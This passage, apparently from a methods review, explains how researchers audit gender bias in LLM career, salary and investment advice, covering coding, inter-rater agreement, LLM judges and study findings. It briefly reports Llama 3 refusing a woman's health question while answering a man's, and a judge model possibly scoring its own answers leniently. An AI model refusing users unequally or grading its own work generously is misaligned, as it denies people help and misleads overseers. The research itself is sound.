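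Their main measure was Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of an answer's words that are x, and the sum covers every different word. Entropy is zero if the answer consists of one word repeated, and higher if it uses many different words about equally often. The researchers also used two other measures of vocabulary variety.

None of these measures reflects the quality of the advice. "Ask for $70,000" and "Ask for $90,000" have the same entropy, so a model could recommend lower salaries to every woman without showing any bias in entropy.

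Prabhune and colleagues found no significant bias at the level of whole categories. They made 48 comparisons, one for each combination of four models, four categories and three measures. Only one was significant at the 5% threshold, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

But differences on individual questions can cancel out in a category average, as in the example of the accountant and the teacher. The researchers therefore ran each version of each question 50 times and tested each question separately. The share of questions with a significant difference ranged from 1% to 38%, depending on the model, the category and the measure.

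The study didn't correct for multiple tests, so about 5% of the questions would show a significant difference by chance alone. GPT-4 Turbo's results, between 1% and 9%, are hard to distinguish from chance. Llama 3's answers differed in entropy on 38% of the health questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 31% of the job questions, far too many to be chance. With 50 answers per gender, the study could detect only differences with a d of about 0.57 or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

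Some of the differences may come from refusals. In one health example, Llama 3 gave the man a detailed answer but refused to answer the woman. A short refusal has a very different entropy from a long answer, so a few more refusals for one gender could make the difference on a question appear significant. Eloundou and colleagues removed refusals from their main analysis and compared them separately.

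The paper also claims, more strongly, that answers to women and men differ substantially on most individual questions. This claim rests on a different test, in which GPT-4o compared just one answer to each version of a question and chose the one with more information. It chose one over the other in 93% to 100% of cases, usually the answer to the man. But two long answers to the same question will almost always differ somewhat, even if both are for women. Without also comparing pairs of answers to the same version, the test can't show how much of the difference is due to gender.

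The judge also always received the man's answer first. Eloundou and colleagues found that their judge often strongly preferred an answer because of its position, so they gave it each pair in both orders. Position alone might not explain why the man's answer won so much more often for Llama 3 than for GPT-4 Turbo, but the study can't separate the effect of position from that of differences between the answers.

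The odds ratios in this part of the paper make the gap look larger than it is. For Llama 3's health answers, the judge preferred the man's answer in 81% of pairs and the woman's in 18%, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.05, or about 20 to 1 in the man's favor, because it divides the woman's odds of winning by the man's. One answer nearly always wins when the other loses, so this method counts the same result twice and roughly squares the 4.5 to 1 ratio.

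### Why studies disagree

Studies that change only the name in a prompt can reach opposite conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one audit in which advice was less favourable for names associated with women, and least favourable for names associated with Black women. In another audit, which used about 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names associated with white women.

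One reason is that the studies give models different tasks. Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and women had about 34% better odds of a favourable decision than men. When they mixed the prompts from that research with real chats, a standard clustering program separated them almost perfectly. A model that favours women in loan decisions may therefore behave differently when a woman asks it for advice.

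Researchers also measure different outcomes. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) compared how models responded to conflicts when the person who acted was a man and when it was a woman. The responses were more punitive and gave more instructions when a man had acted, and used more therapeutic language when a woman had. Researchers who counted only punitive language would conclude that the models were biased against men, but those studying benevolent sexism might find the therapeutic language more worrying, because it could suggest that women need help where men need correction.

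The format of the answer limits what a study can find. Tonneau and colleagues asked for only "yes", "no" or a number, which makes answers easy to compare but excludes remarks about children and changes of tone. The choice of cue also affects the result. If the direction that most cues agreed on is taken as correct, a researcher who used only one cue in their study would have got the direction of the gender gap wrong in 22.6% of cases. Names never gave the wrong direction by this standard, but some other cues did.

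Averaging over models can be as misleading as averaging over questions. Born and colleagues found an average salary gap of $5,820 across their four models, but the gap was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B. Without Claude, the average would have been about $2,500. For this reason, they emphasise that all four models recommended lower salaries to women, and treat the size of the gap as specific to each model.

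## Coding what the advice says

A recommended salary is already a number, but most advice is several paragraphs of text. To compare what women and men are told, researchers have to turn the text into something they can count. Methods that need little interpretation are easy to repeat but miss much of what an answer means to the woman who reads it.

### Numbers, words and topics

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number or a ranking, which is easy to record but limits what the answer can contain. When Born and colleagues had models rank 25 employment terms, for example, the answers couldn't include other terms or a warning against asking for too much.

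Researchers can use word lists to code free text. Abeliuk and colleagues counted hedges, such as "perhaps" and "probably", and boosters, such as "definitely" and "clearly", per 1,000 words. Frequent hedges suggest tentative advice. But these counts leave out the rest of the sentence. "You should definitely be careful about asking for more" counts as confident, although the advice is to hold back.

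A word list also works only if the researcher knows which words to look for. The alternative is to compare all the words and see which ones are unusually common for one group. Abeliuk and colleagues did this for nouns and adjectives. Applied to gender, their formula is:

odds ratio = ((a + 0.5) × M) / ((b + 0.5) × W)

Here a is how often a word appears in answers to women, b is how often it appears in answers to men, and W and M are the total numbers of words in the two sets. Adding 0.5 prevents division by zero when one set never contains the word. If "flexible" appears 60 times in 50,000 words written for women and 20 times in 50,000 words written for men, the ratio is 60.5/20.5, or about 2.95. Its logarithm, the log-odds ratio, is about 1.08. If the counts were swapped, it would be −1.08, so equally strong differences in either direction get scores of equal size.

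Comparing so many words produces false alarms. Abeliuk and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the words a study reports. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and misses fewer real differences.

Researchers still have to interpret the resulting word list. In GPT-4o mini's employment advice, "network" was more common for people with high-status names and "exceptional" for people with low-status names. Abeliuk and colleagues describe the low-status group's words as warm but generic. The counts alone can't confirm this, because "exceptional" might be praise for the user or a description of the CV she should write.

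Some differences on a list of distinguishing words are trivial. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, had LLMs write persuasive messages and political arguments for female or male recipients, so they varied the recipient's gender, not the user's. The word that most distinguished Llama 3.3 70B's arguments for women was "woman", which it used 248 times in those arguments and 3 times in its arguments for men, but this only shows the model following its instructions. "Family" (62 uses for women, 32 for men) and "innovation" (2 for women, 27 for men) are more informative.

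Counting words also treats "nursery fees" and "day care" as unrelated. Clustering avoids this by converting each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouping phrases with similar embeddings, which tend to have similar meanings. In Born and colleagues' first experiment, 6,000 free-text answers yielded 139,151 raw terms, or about 23 per answer. The researchers sorted these into employment terms using fixed rules and clustering, then checked the results by hand. The 25 terms that models ranked in the second experiment came from this work, so the models' own advice shaped the list.

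Clustering groups answers by what they mention, not by what they recommend, so "ask about childcare" and "don't mention childcare until you have an offer" could easily end up in the same cluster.

### A codebook for career advice

A human reader can tell those two sentences apart. In human coding, researchers write a codebook, which defines each label and when to apply it, and coders then read the answers and label them. A short codebook for career advice might look like this:

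| Code | Apply it if the answer | Don't apply it if |
|---|---|---|
| Raises childcare unprompted | mentions looking after children | the user mentioned children first |
| Urges caution | warns that asking for something could harm the user's prospects or relationships | the warning is routine, such as to get an offer in writing |
| Suggests asking for more | encourages the user to seek better pay or terms | it only tells the user to find out what the offer includes |
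| Supplies a wish | states what the user wants, although the user hasn't said so | it asks what the user wants |

Suppose Carolina and Rodrigo each have an offer of $70,000 for an accounting job and ask how to respond. Carolina's answer, which is invented, reads:

> Thank them and tell them how excited you are. You could ask whether there's any room on salary, but don't push too hard, because you'll want a good relationship with your new manager. It's also worth asking about help with childcare.

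Rodrigo's, also invented, reads:

> Thank them and ask for $78,000, which is in line with similar jobs. If they can't go that high, ask for a signing bonus or an earlier pay review. Get the final offer in writing before you resign.

Carolina's answer gets all four codes. Rodrigo's gets only "suggests asking for more", because its suggestion to get the offer in writing is routine advice. Both answers get the code for asking for more, even though hers proposes a timid question and his proposes a specific figure. If the difference matters, the codebook needs another code, such as "names a figure above the offer".

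A third answer might include the sentence "Think about whether the hours will work for your family." A search for "childcare" would miss it. One coder might think it obviously refers to childcare, while another might object that "family" could mean a husband or an elderly parent. Both readings are reasonable, so the researchers have to choose a rule. They could reserve the childcare code for answers that mention children and create a separate code for other family duties. They would then have to recheck the answers they had already coded.

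Finding such cases in a pilot saves work later. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of how models' written reasoning relates to biased answers, refined its definitions on 12 examples before two annotators independently labelled 100. Researchers can also ask coders for evidence. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) had annotators compare 50 daughter–son pairs of children's stories written by LLMs and score each pair from −2 to +2 on each of five aspects. The annotators were told to support any nonzero score with brief evidence from the text where possible. Other people can then check the score against the passage.

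### How well coders agree

If two coders often disagree, the rules may be unclear, or the label may depend on personal judgement. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 answers urges caution:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 180 answers, or 90%. But both coders say "no" most of the time, so they would often agree even if their decisions were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

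κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder says "yes" to 20% of the answers. By chance, both would say "yes" to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and "no" to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are called moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

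The correction matters most for rare codes. Suppose both coders say "yes" to 2 answers, both say "no" to 178, and each again says "yes" to 10 that the other marks "no". They still agree on 90% of answers, but kappa is only about 0.11, because each coder found 12 cautious answers and they agreed on only 2 of them.

Real scores vary in the same way. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of labels, slightly less than in the first example. Their kappa was higher, at 0.76, because they would have agreed less often by chance.

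People can find it hard to recognise gender bias consistently. *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025) had crowd workers label documents as biased towards women, biased towards men or neutral. The workers had detailed instructions and examples, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got less than 80% of the test questions right. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.575.

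High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are right. The three annotators for *Once Upon a Bias* were all aged 18 to 25, had engineering backgrounds and spoke Sinhala as their first language. People with so much in common might agree because they share assumptions.

Coders can disagree about individual texts and still detect a real pattern across the whole set. When Pauli and colleagues asked people which of two texts was warmer or more emotional, agreement on individual pairs was as low as 0.09, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Yet across all the pairs, people chose the text for the female recipient significantly more often.

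This is possible because random errors usually shrink a gap without reversing it. Suppose 40% of answers to women and 20% of answers to men urge caution, and a coder mislabels a random tenth of the answers. The coder will report about 42% and 26%, so the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 16.

### LLM judges

Coding 80,000 answers at one minute each would take one person more than 1,300 hours. Researchers therefore often give the codebook to an LLM judge and compare a sample of its labels with labels assigned by people.

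Judges agree with people more on some labels than on others. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two judges labelled 100 stories that four people had also labelled. The judges matched the people's majority view 82% and 86% of the time on how a story allocated status, but only about 70% of the time on who the main character was. In a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for harmful gender stereotypes but at only 0.48 for simpler language.

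*BiasTrace* used DeepSeek-V3.2 as its judge. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.84 on four labels, including whether the reasoning made an assumption about a group, and 0.30 to 0.46 on two others, including whether the reasoning acknowledged bias. *BiasTrace* dropped two further labels with agreement below 0.3, which makes the remaining results more reliable but limits the study to the kinds of bias that the judge can recognise.

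Codes that require fine distinctions are often hard to apply reliably. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what models do when users disagree with them. When responses were coded into four categories for what happened to the disputed claim, the kappa was 0.54 between two people and 0.52 between the judge and a person. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to the code, but some of it came from the judge, which matched the two people only 44.9% of the time even where they agreed with each other. When the researchers reduced the code to whether the model kept or dropped the claim, this figure rose to 85.2%. For career advice, a judge may similarly be more reliable at deciding whether an answer urges caution than at grading how cautious it is.

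A judge can also appear to agree with people better than they agree with one another. Abeliuk and colleagues' judge correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of helpfulness, while pairs of people correlated at only 0.15. This doesn't show that the judge codes better than a person, because the researchers compared it with the average of three people's ratings, which contains less random error than one person's and is therefore easier to match.

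The instructions given to a model that codes the advice can also affect the results. Pauli and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid a score of "no difference" where possible, and it found a difference in at least one of 19 categories in 94% of the message pairs it judged. When the researchers swapped the order of the two messages, its scores stayed the same in only 75% of cases. They averaged the scores from both orders, which protects the overall comparison. But when a model is told to avoid "no difference", the share of pairs it scores as different is a poor measure of how common gender differences are.

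Labelling errors can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with different models and settings, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The LLM labels led to the wrong statistical conclusion in 31% to 50% of cases, even with models that were highly capable at the time. Small changes to the set-up could make a correct conclusion wrong.

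### When the judge shares the model's bias

Errors are a bigger problem when they depend on the user's gender. Suppose 20% of answers to women and 20% of answers to men urge caution. The judge labels all the men's answers correctly, but wrongly labels a tenth of the women's answers that don't urge caution as urging it. Its labels will show caution in 28% of answers to women and 20% of answers to men. With equal numbers of women and men, it will still agree with a perfect coder on 96% of the answers. Researchers should therefore check agreement separately for each gender.

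A judge could also make the opposite error and miss a real gap. If a model suggests flexible hours to women because it associates women with childcare, a judge with the same association may rate the suggestion as thoughtful rather than stereotyped.

A model used as a judge might also be lenient towards its own answers. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for nine kinds of bias, including gender and caste, and used one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, as the judge for some tasks. When models had to choose between two groups, the researchers scored the answers by matching text. GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotypical choice every time it answered, close to the average of 98%. When models completed sentences, GPT-5.4-mini judged the results, and its own stereotype score was 57%, compared with an average of about 82%.

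It may really have written fewer stereotypes in that task, since other models' scores also varied between tasks. Kumar and colleagues analysed the judge's reliability, but a judge with good overall agreement could still score one model too leniently. Having another developer's model judge the same answers would test for this more directly.

Pauli and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the judge model by replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B. The pattern of gender differences across the 19 categories was similar, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

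But judges from different developers can miss the same problems. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,580 associations from stories by 23 LLMs, such as one between women and administrative jobs. The same models and 247 people in the UK then rated how harmful the associations were. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.62. The models rated associations involving gender as slightly more harmful than people did, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They rated those involving marital status, age and income as less harmful, and this pattern was similar across developers.

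This could matter for advice to women, because a judge that detects stereotypes about women in general might still miss those about wives or single mothers, which concern both gender and marital status.

### Critical discourse analysis

Some features of advice are hard to reduce to codes. Critical discourse analysis is a close reading of what a text treats as normal: who it presents as responsible for a problem, which goals it presents as worthwhile, and what it leaves out. The analyst argues for an interpretation and supports it with quotations.

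In *When LLMs Enter Everyday Feminism on Chinese Social Media*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a feminist version of this method to 139 answers from DeepSeek about women's growth. They looked at which resources the answers encouraged women to gather, how women were supposed to act, and what counted as an achievement. They used ordinary content analysis for the social media posts that shared these answers and for readers' comments.

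Close reading can reveal omissions that word counts don't capture. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study of 40 "life-changing" articles by ChatGPT, which presented women as powerful and independent but rarely explained how they had succeeded. Counting flattering words would have made these articles look favorable to women.

With this method, two careful analysts can interpret the same answers differently, and no simple score measures how well they agree. The analysis of DeepSeek's answers also lacked matched answers to men, so it couldn't show whether men would have got the same advice. A researcher could find out by turning the interpretation into a code, such as "presents an unfair workplace as a problem for the user to overcome", and applying it to matched answers to women and men.

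### Hiding the user's gender from coders

A coder who knows that a user is a woman may find "don't push too hard" condescending, but think the same words sensible for a man. The codes would then differ even if the answers were identical. To prevent this, researchers can blind the coders by removing names and other signs of gender from the answers and shuffling the answers before coding.

LLM judges may need blinding too. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested whether telling judges the supposed gender, age or ethnicity of a text's author changed their verdicts. Gender labels had little effect, but the texts were explanations and creative writing, not personal advice. Age labels had a strong effect, yet the judges' stated reasons almost never mentioned them, so those reasons are not a reliable way to check whether a label influenced a verdict.

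Gendered words in an answer can reveal to a blinded judge whether it was written for a woman or a man. In Pauli and colleagues' study, such words appeared in 11% of the messages for women and 13% of those for men, but in 98% of the arguments for women and 73% of those for men. The researchers replaced these words by hand with neutral ones and ran the judge again. The new results correlated with the old ones at about 0.99, so the gendered words had little influence on the judge.

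Replacing gendered words with neutral ones doesn't always hide the reader's gender from coders. One argument against a carbon tax addressed the reader as a woman who understood how to make ends meet for her family. If "woman" becomes "person", a coder may still guess that the reader is a woman from the passage about the family budget. The researcher can't remove that passage because it is part of what the study measures, so more stereotyped answers are harder to blind.

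Researchers can at least test how much this matters. After the coding, they can ask coders to guess each user's gender and check how often the guesses are right. They can also give some coders the same answer with "Carolina" changed to "Rodrigo". If the codes change with the name, the difference comes from the coders, not the advice.

### From a difference to a stereotype

To call a difference in advice stereotypical, researchers need evidence of what people believe about women. If a chatbot mentioned dental insurance more often to women than to men, for example, the difference would not match any familiar belief about women. Researchers also need to choose their interpretation before seeing the results. Otherwise, the same researcher might attribute more training suggestions for women to a belief that women are less competent, and fewer to a belief that they are less ambitious.

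Researchers can have independent raters judge each item without knowing which users received it. Born and colleagues, for example, asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each employment term with the traditional roles of breadwinner and caregiver. Researchers can then check whether the items raters associate with women are also the ones the model recommends more often to women.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two such orderings match. Suppose raters order five items from most associated with men to most associated with women: stock options, relocation, dental insurance, flexible hours and parental leave. If ranking the items by how far the model's recommendations lean toward men gives the same order, the correlation is 1. If only relocation and dental insurance swap places, it is 0.9. A correlation near 0 would mean the differences between the model's recommendations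 to men and to women had little to do with the raters' associations.

Results also depend on what researchers ask the raters. Le Jeune and colleagues asked separately whether an association reinforced a harmful stereotype and whether it was common in real life, because a stereotype can match a real average. They counted an association as harmful only if its median harm rating was at least 4 out of 5, and only 15% qualified. Many of the others were harmless, like the association between being old and being retired.

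Kumar and colleagues instead used published social science to decide which choices were stereotypical. This method requires no new raters, but it can identify only stereotypes that other researchers have already described.

Le Jeune and colleagues used only raters in the UK, about 90% of them White, and acknowledge that they may have missed stereotypes familiar elsewhere. The ratings apply to items, not individual answers, so an answer that mentions parental leave to a woman may simply be thorough.

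## Advice on careers, pay and money

Job negotiations suit audits well because a chatbot can answer with a salary figure, which should be the same for two candidates with the same job and experience. Candidates can also negotiate for other things, such as stock options or parental leave. The October 2026 study by Born and colleagues measured advice on both salary and these other benefits.

### What to ask for in a new job

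For their first experiment, Born and colleagues based the requests on how mid-level and senior professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during courses at two large American universities. Each candidate was a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant, aged 35 or 45, who stated that they were a woman or a man. There were 500 queries for each of these 12 combinations, or 6,000 in total. The researchers deliberately included little else about the candidates, so the models were free to infer what a candidate might want.

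Men got higher salary recommendations in all three occupations and at both ages. The average gap was $2,408, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true gap) of $2,097 to $2,720.

The advice on other terms also differed. Advice to women contained most of the mentions of childcare support, 69% of those of parental leave, and 68% of those of mental health support and wellness programmes. Advice to men contained 64% of the mentions of severance packages and 89% of those of client engagement. These percentages show how each term's mentions were split between women and men, not how often the term came up.

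In the second experiment, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The queries signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. All the names were typical of White Americans, so that race would not vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 20,000 queries. They recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked 25 employment terms by importance.

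All four models recommended higher target salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Born and colleagues warn against relying on the pooled gap of $5,820, because it depends on how much weight each model gets.

The models also gave men a wider negotiating range. The distance between the lowest and highest figures was $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women with Claude, and $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women with GPT-5.4-mini. Born and colleagues interpret this as giving men more flexibility. Part of the difference may follow from men's higher targets, since a range of 15% either side of a higher salary covers more dollars.

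Every term except wellness programmes ranked differently by gender, with ten ranking higher for women and 14 for men. The table lists the largest differences. Its last column converts each odds ratio into the approximate chance that a term makes the top part of a woman's list, assuming it has an even chance of making the top part of a man's.

| Employment term | Odds ratio (above 1 = ranked higher for women) | Chance for a woman if it is 50% for a man |
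|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

The models ranked some terms lower for women, including salary increases. A woman who followed this advice would ask for less money and also treat money as less of a priority. But models that moved remote work and parental leave up women's lists had to move other terms down, so the lower rank of stock options doesn't necessarily reflect a separate assumption that women care less about them.

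The results for wellness programmes depended on the format. In the first experiment, the models brought them up more often for women. In the second, where everyone's list included them, the models ranked them about equally for women and men. A model may mention something unprompted more often to women without treating it as more important for them.

Born and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with ratings from their 500 US adults, who scored each term from −10 (strongly associated with the breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with the caregiver). The more strongly people associated a term with the breadwinner, the higher the models tended to rank it for men relative to women (r = −0.71). The correlation is negative because the breadwinner end of the scale was negative. With only 25 terms, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but even a correlation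 of −0.45 would be a clear relationship, and the pattern appeared in all four models.

The raters judged the terms by family role, not by gender, and unsurprisingly associated childcare support with caregivers. The correlation shows that the models gave the terms associated with caregivers to women and those associated with breadwinners to men, although no candidate had mentioned a family. None of the women had said that she valued flexibility, even if women do value it more than men on average.

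The study used only American jobs, names and raters. Its results apply only to the model versions tested, and developers update the models often. The fixed list of 25 terms also excluded any other advice.

### The $120,000 example

In a much-quoted example with a far larger pay gap, ChatGPT's o3 model advised a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same prompt to ask for $400,000, according to TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025). The article attributes the example to research co-authored by Ivan Yamshchikov, who supplied the screenshots.

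The example is a single pair of answers. It is not among the study's results, and the study did not test o3. None of the paper's three experiments tested advice on career choices or goal-setting, although TNW reports that the researchers did.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on salary advice. The user opened the request with a sentence such as "I am a female", then said that they were applying for a junior or senior specialist post in Denver, in one of five fields, and asked what salary to request. The model had to reply with only a dollar figure. The researchers collected 30 answers to each version of the request from each of four models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus.

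Other versions of the request replaced the user's sex with an ethnic group (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) or a migrant status (expatriate, migrant or refugee). Overall, 111 of 400 comparisons (28%) were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

For each model and job, the researchers compared ten pairs of users, of which six differed in ethnicity, three in migrant status and one in sex. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were therefore between women and men, and it is unclear from the total of 111 how many of those 40 were significant. Sorokovikova and colleagues do report that some of the salaries recommended to women were substantially lower than those recommended to men. TNW reported that the gaps were largest in law and medicine and close to zero in the social sciences.

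In a further test, a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases. The researchers built these two users by combining the characteristics with the highest and lowest average salaries, so the result shows that differences can add up, but not how much of the gap comes from gender.

In another of the paper's experiments, the models judged whether a user's answer to an exam question was correct. Wherever the difference between women and men was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often, even when those answers were wrong. This leniency could harm women preparing for an exam, because they need to be told when they are wrong.

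### Smaller gaps and null results

An earlier audit of ChatGPT, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), found a consistent but much smaller gap in recommended pay. Each of four versions, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024), received 98,800 prompts. The user was a recent graduate negotiating for a job at Google, and the gender cue was a sentence such as "My pronouns are she/her". All four versions recommended higher salaries to users with he/him pronouns than to those with she/her pronouns. The difference was statistically significant, but only about $1,000, or 1% of the salary.

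The researchers also wrote the request from the employer's side, with a hiring manager describing the same candidate as "he" or "she" and asking what to offer. No version showed a significant difference between women and men. GPT-4o recommended offering women $551 more, but this difference did not meet the study's very strict threshold for significance.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can treat women and men alike when it evaluates them for an employer, yet differently when it advises them. It isn't conclusive, because the tests differed in the gender cue as well as in who was asking. People choose whether to state their pronouns, so doing so may suggest more about them than their gender. In one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding a sentence that stated they/them pronouns raised the recommendation by $3,936 compared with no pronoun sentence, much more than the difference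 between "he" and "she".

The model version and the graduate's degree subject affected the recommendations far more than gender did. GPT-4o recommended at least $20,000 more to employees than the oldest version did. Averaged over the four versions, computer science graduates got recommendations about $15,000 higher than education graduates for the same job title. Far more women than men take education degrees in the United States, so this difference could lower women's average recommendation even if the model ignored gender. The difference may be partly justified, since the prompt said that the project required expertise in the graduate's subject.

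Khern-am-nuai (2025) found no evidence of gender discrimination in a related task, in which eight models suggested hourly rates for 60,000 freelancers on an online platform. The rates did differ greatly by country and age. The models included GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended lower salaries for women in the second experiment by Born and colleagues, so the same model can show a gender gap in one pay audit but not in another. One possible reason is that a freelancer's profile gives the model more information than a short request from a job candidate.

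### Which career to consider

Advice on choosing a career comes before advice on pay and may matter more. The first studies of it tested models that have since been replaced. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) compared the jobs that ChatGPT and LLaMA recommended when researchers varied the pronouns and nationality. ChatGPT's suggestions differed by gender in similar ways across nationalities.

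*Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) examined lists of ten careers that ChatGPT suggested to girls and boys in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi. In all four languages, boys got more suggestions in technology and engineering, while girls got more in art and writing. Other differences varied by language, which a test in English alone would not have shown. Boys were more likely to get architecture in English and Danish, but slightly less likely in Catalan. Girls got more suggestions about caring for animals and the environment, though these were rare for both girls and boys in Hindi.

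*Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked Llama and Gemma models to recommend university programmes to users with different profiles, then compared the recommendations with the users' stated interests. The models tended to suggest engineering to men and social policy to women and transgender users, and men's recommendations matched their interests better. This poorer match for women is stronger evidence of a problem than a difference in recommendations alone, because it means women got worse answers to the question they had asked.

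Women and transgender users still got many suggestions in social policy when the prompt emphasised a strong background in engineering. This suggests that the model gave a stereotype more weight than the user's stated skills, rather than using it only to fill in missing information.

Women and men may both get useful suggestions, but worded differently. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) argues that equal access to answers doesn't guarantee answers of equal quality. The audit gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B career questions from users of different ages, genders and nationalities. It measured refusals separately from differences in tone, framing and expressions of uncertainty, which a study of refusals alone would miss.

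A pair of Llama 3 answers collected by Prabhune and colleagues shows what such a difference can look like. Both the man and the woman had more than ten years of management experience at the retailer Target and wanted a well-paid job without direct responsibility for other people. The model congratulated the man on his "impressive tenure" and his leadership experience, and the woman on her "long-term commitment". It suggested operations manager to him and compliance officer to her, citing her attention to detail. Her answer also offered salary ranges, so it wasn't simply less useful. A single pair could differ by chance, but a codebook might look for differences like these, such as whether an answer describes the same career as leadership or as loyalty.

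### Saving and investing

When giving financial advice, a model that assumes women dislike risk may recommend safer investments to them. Shares usually earn more over several decades, though their value can fall sharply, so this advice may leave women with less money when they retire.

In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) of Tel Aviv University tested GPT-4 with 2,400 requests for advice. The only cue to a user's gender was an occupation associated with women or men. Users in occupations associated with women got less risky advice that focused more on avoiding losses, in simpler and more patronising language.

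Gal Oestreicher-Singer gave further details in an interview for CTech's *The researcher who proved ChatGPT is sexist*. One pair of prompts described a preschool teacher and a construction worker, both 30 years old, who each earned $41,000 a year and had $150,000 to invest. Other pairs compared a nurse with a web developer and a senior nurse with an engineering manager. GPT-4 suggested alternative investments, which carry more risk, to 20% of users in occupations associated with women and 44% of users in occupations associated with men. It was also twice as likely to suggest starting a business to users in occupations associated with men. It more often advised users in occupations associated with women to pay off debts, buy insurance or consult a professional.

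These differences are large, but occupation indicates more about a user than their gender. A construction worker can become a self-employed builder more easily than a nurse can open a hospital. Jobs with the same salary may also have different pensions and layoff risks, and these are good reasons to invest differently. GPT-4 might have given the same advice to a male nurse. To find out, researchers would have to compare men and women within each occupation by stating the user's gender.

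The findings on tone are also open to interpretation. Oestreicher-Singer describes "invest" as more commanding than "consider investing", and says that users assumed to be women got the more commanding wording. In other studies of advice, researchers look for the opposite pattern, with hedged suggestions for women and confident ones for men. Either pattern could reflect a stereotype, so it matters which one the researchers predicted.

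Gaps are smaller when only the gender changes. *The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) tested 33 models from five developers with prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money than men into equity funds, which hold shares in many companies. That is $1,800 less for someone investing $100,000. The gap persisted across developers and model generations. It shrank when the prompt included more information about the investor, but did not disappear.

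Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year. Advice based on women's requests led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than advice based on men's. Savings were nearly identical, and most of the difference arose because the model recommended keeping 2.94 percentage points less in shares.

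The women and men had written different requests, so the $60,000 is not a measure of stereotyping. To separate the effect of stated gender from the effect of the request itself, the researchers took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a single round of advice, labeling the writer a woman rather than a man reduced the recommended share in diversified equity funds by 0.54 percentage points. Whatever the label, the recommended share was a further 0.96 points lower for requests written by women than for those written by men. The label made no difference to advice on riskier holdings such as individual stocks and cryptocurrency.

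The effect of the label is small compared with the random variation in the advice. When GPT-5.2 answered the same request five times, the recommended share typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points. One woman could not notice a difference of 0.54 points, though across many users it would consistently push women towards safer investments. The effect may be smaller than the one Foltyn and Olsson found because real people's requests contain more detail than short test prompts. The studies also measured slightly different things, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

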